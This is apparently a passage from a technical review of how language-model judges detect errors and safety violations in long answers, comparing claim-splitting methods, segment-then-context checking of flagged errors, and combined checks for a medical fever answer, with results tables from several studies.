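Many systems have a language model rewrite the text as a list of separate claims, which introduces errors that splitting at full stops avoids by leaving the wording unchanged. If "Aspirin is fine for adults with a fever" becomes "Aspirin is fine for a fever," the judge may flag a violation that isn't in the original. The rewriting can also remove a real violation. The judge misses the false statistic in "95% of toddler fevers are gone within twelve hours" if the claim it receives is "Toddler fevers pass."

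Hu and colleagues describe four kinds of splitting error: lost context, vague wording, needless fragments and altered meaning. On a set of ChatGPT responses, FactScore's splitting method lowered GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy from 65% to 58%. When a model reviewed and corrected the list of claims, accuracy rose to 67%, which suggests that bad splitting had caused most of the loss.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, measured how often the rewritten claims departed from the text. They applied three splitting methods to 200 long answers by GPT-4 on varied subjects, and two judge models checked whether each claim followed from the original:

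| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Claims that didn't follow from the answer | Such claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 26 | 7% to 9% | about 2 |
| VeriScore | 53 | 3% to 4% | about 2 |
| TriQua | 50 | 1.5% to 2% | just under 1 |

Even at a 2% error rate, a typical list therefore contains about one claim that the answer didn't make. Some of these claims may be true, but under an any-violation rule a single false one can cause a clean answer to fail. The error rates were below 1% on simpler biographies. Language models made all these judgements, so the figures are approximate.

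TriQua keeps each qualifier attached to its claim, such as a date to a population figure, so it loses fewer of them. Liu and colleagues tested it on short, complex claims with the evidence supplied. Checking each claim whole still scored slightly higher with one large model (an F1 of 86.2% versus 85.9%) and clearly higher with a smaller one (87.6% versus 83.5%). TriQua's main weakness was rejecting too many sound claims.

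*VetScore* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system for veterinary answers, found similar splitting problems in 11 of the 120 segments it inspected, including five changes of meaning. Most were minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores. *FineVerify* (2026) found one error in a sample of 30 questions. A model had split the condition that an author "was nominated twice" for an award into two statements, which changed what the system had to count. In the fever example, the equivalent would be splitting "no more than four doses in 24 hours" into one claim about doses and another about 24 hours.

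### Searching widely, then checking each flag in context

A judge can avoid most of these errors by checking each part with the whole answer available. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this approach on solutions to mathematical problems. A model divides the solution in two and each half in two again, giving up to seven texts to check, including the full solution. For each check, the model is given the entire solution but looks for errors only in the selected text.

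A separate request then checks each suspected error. The model receives the problem, the full solution and a description of one error, and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. It does this 16 times, and the solution's score comes from its worst suspected error:

score(solution) = highest share of "serious" verdicts for any one error

The researchers compared this with asking a judge 16 times whether the full solution was valid. They set the thresholds so that each method wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. These are the shares of invalid solutions that each method rejected, using gpt-oss-120b, an older model that they chose partly for its limited ability:

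| Test | Judging the whole | Searching, then checking | The same, with a specially trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On the research problems, the new method did better at every token budget tested, so extra computation doesn't explain all of the improvement. GPT-5 mini also improved on all three tests, though only by 3 points on Hard2Verify. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test solutions, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new problems.

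Under a stricter rule that allowed no false rejections, the untrained system rejected none of the invalid Putnam100 solutions, because at least one valid solution scored as high as any invalid one. Training the checker to distinguish serious errors from minor or imaginary ones raised the rejection rate for invalid solutions to 86%.

Nie and colleagues also added the context check to an existing system that examines a proof in self-contained blocks. On Hard2Verify, with at most 5% false rejections allowed, the system rejected 94% of invalid solutions, up from 90%. With no false rejections allowed, it rejected 93%, up from 0%. This is good evidence that checking flags in context removes false alarms caused by splitting the proof.

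The method also found errors in all 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI that the researchers reviewed, and experts confirmed the errors. The papers' main conclusions held after correction, so these were faults in mostly sound texts, much like localized violations. But the study doesn't report how many false errors the system flagged.

Segment-by-segment checking can miss an omitted medical warning because no segment shows that anything is missing, whereas an omitted proof step leaves a break in the argument. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits a claim, then re-checks the evidence against the full claim. It has a separate category for claims that seem supported until omitted context is considered, but it does not solve that problem.

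### A combined check for the fever answer

Nobody seems to have tested all of these methods together on medical advice. A reasonable combination would use three kinds of request, each with a narrow task.

To find omissions, the judge would read the whole answer against a short list of essential points, such as whether a medicine suits the child and when to call an ambulance. A person could write the list, or a model could draft it from trusted sources. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) does something similar for news. It compares an article with other reports from the same time and describes the facts the article left out. In another request, the judge would search the whole answer for any two passages that give conflicting advice.

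The judge would check each of the 40 sentences for local faults, with the question and the full answer in view. Splitting the answer at sentence boundaries avoids the rewriting errors, and a low threshold for flagging a sentence would make misses less likely.

A final check would then compare each flag with the full answer, as Nie and colleagues did. It should dismiss the flag on "half an aspirin never hurt anyone," because the next sentence tells the parent to ignore that claim. It should also confirm the flag on the original aspirin sentence.

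These checks should probably be separate requests. When Zhang's judges split both the answer and the reference in one reply, they did worse on ASQA than when they split only the reference. Doing both in one reply may give the judge too much to track, although Zhang didn't test the same checks in separate replies.

The context check brings back the 39 good sentences and any halo effect they cause, so a judge might excuse the aspirin recommendation because the rest of the answer sounds responsible. The developer could require the judge to quote the words that make a flagged sentence safe before dismissing the flag. The judge would find such words near the rejected quotation but not near the aspirin recommendation.

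### Matching the method to the violation

| Violation | Most suitable method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe or false sentence in a long answer | Check segments, then check each flag in context | Good for each part separately, on guard models and mathematics |
| A sentence that depends on another, or a quotation that the answer rejects | Ask about one sentence with the whole answer in view | Indirect, mainly from translation and mathematics |
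| A contradiction between distant passages | Ask for conflicts across the whole answer | A proposal, with no direct test in these studies |
| A missing warning | Check the whole answer against a short list of essential points | Good on factual questions, if the list is sound |
| A false impression made from true sentences | Read the whole answer, with a person reviewing important cases | Weak, since whole-text judging did only somewhat better than chance |

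A single reading of the whole may be enough for a strong judge to catch ordinary factual errors in a short answer, and it uses less compute. Guard models differ in how much recall they lose at 900 words, so a developer should run both methods on the same answers, with the aspirin added to some and the warning about ibuprofen removed from others.
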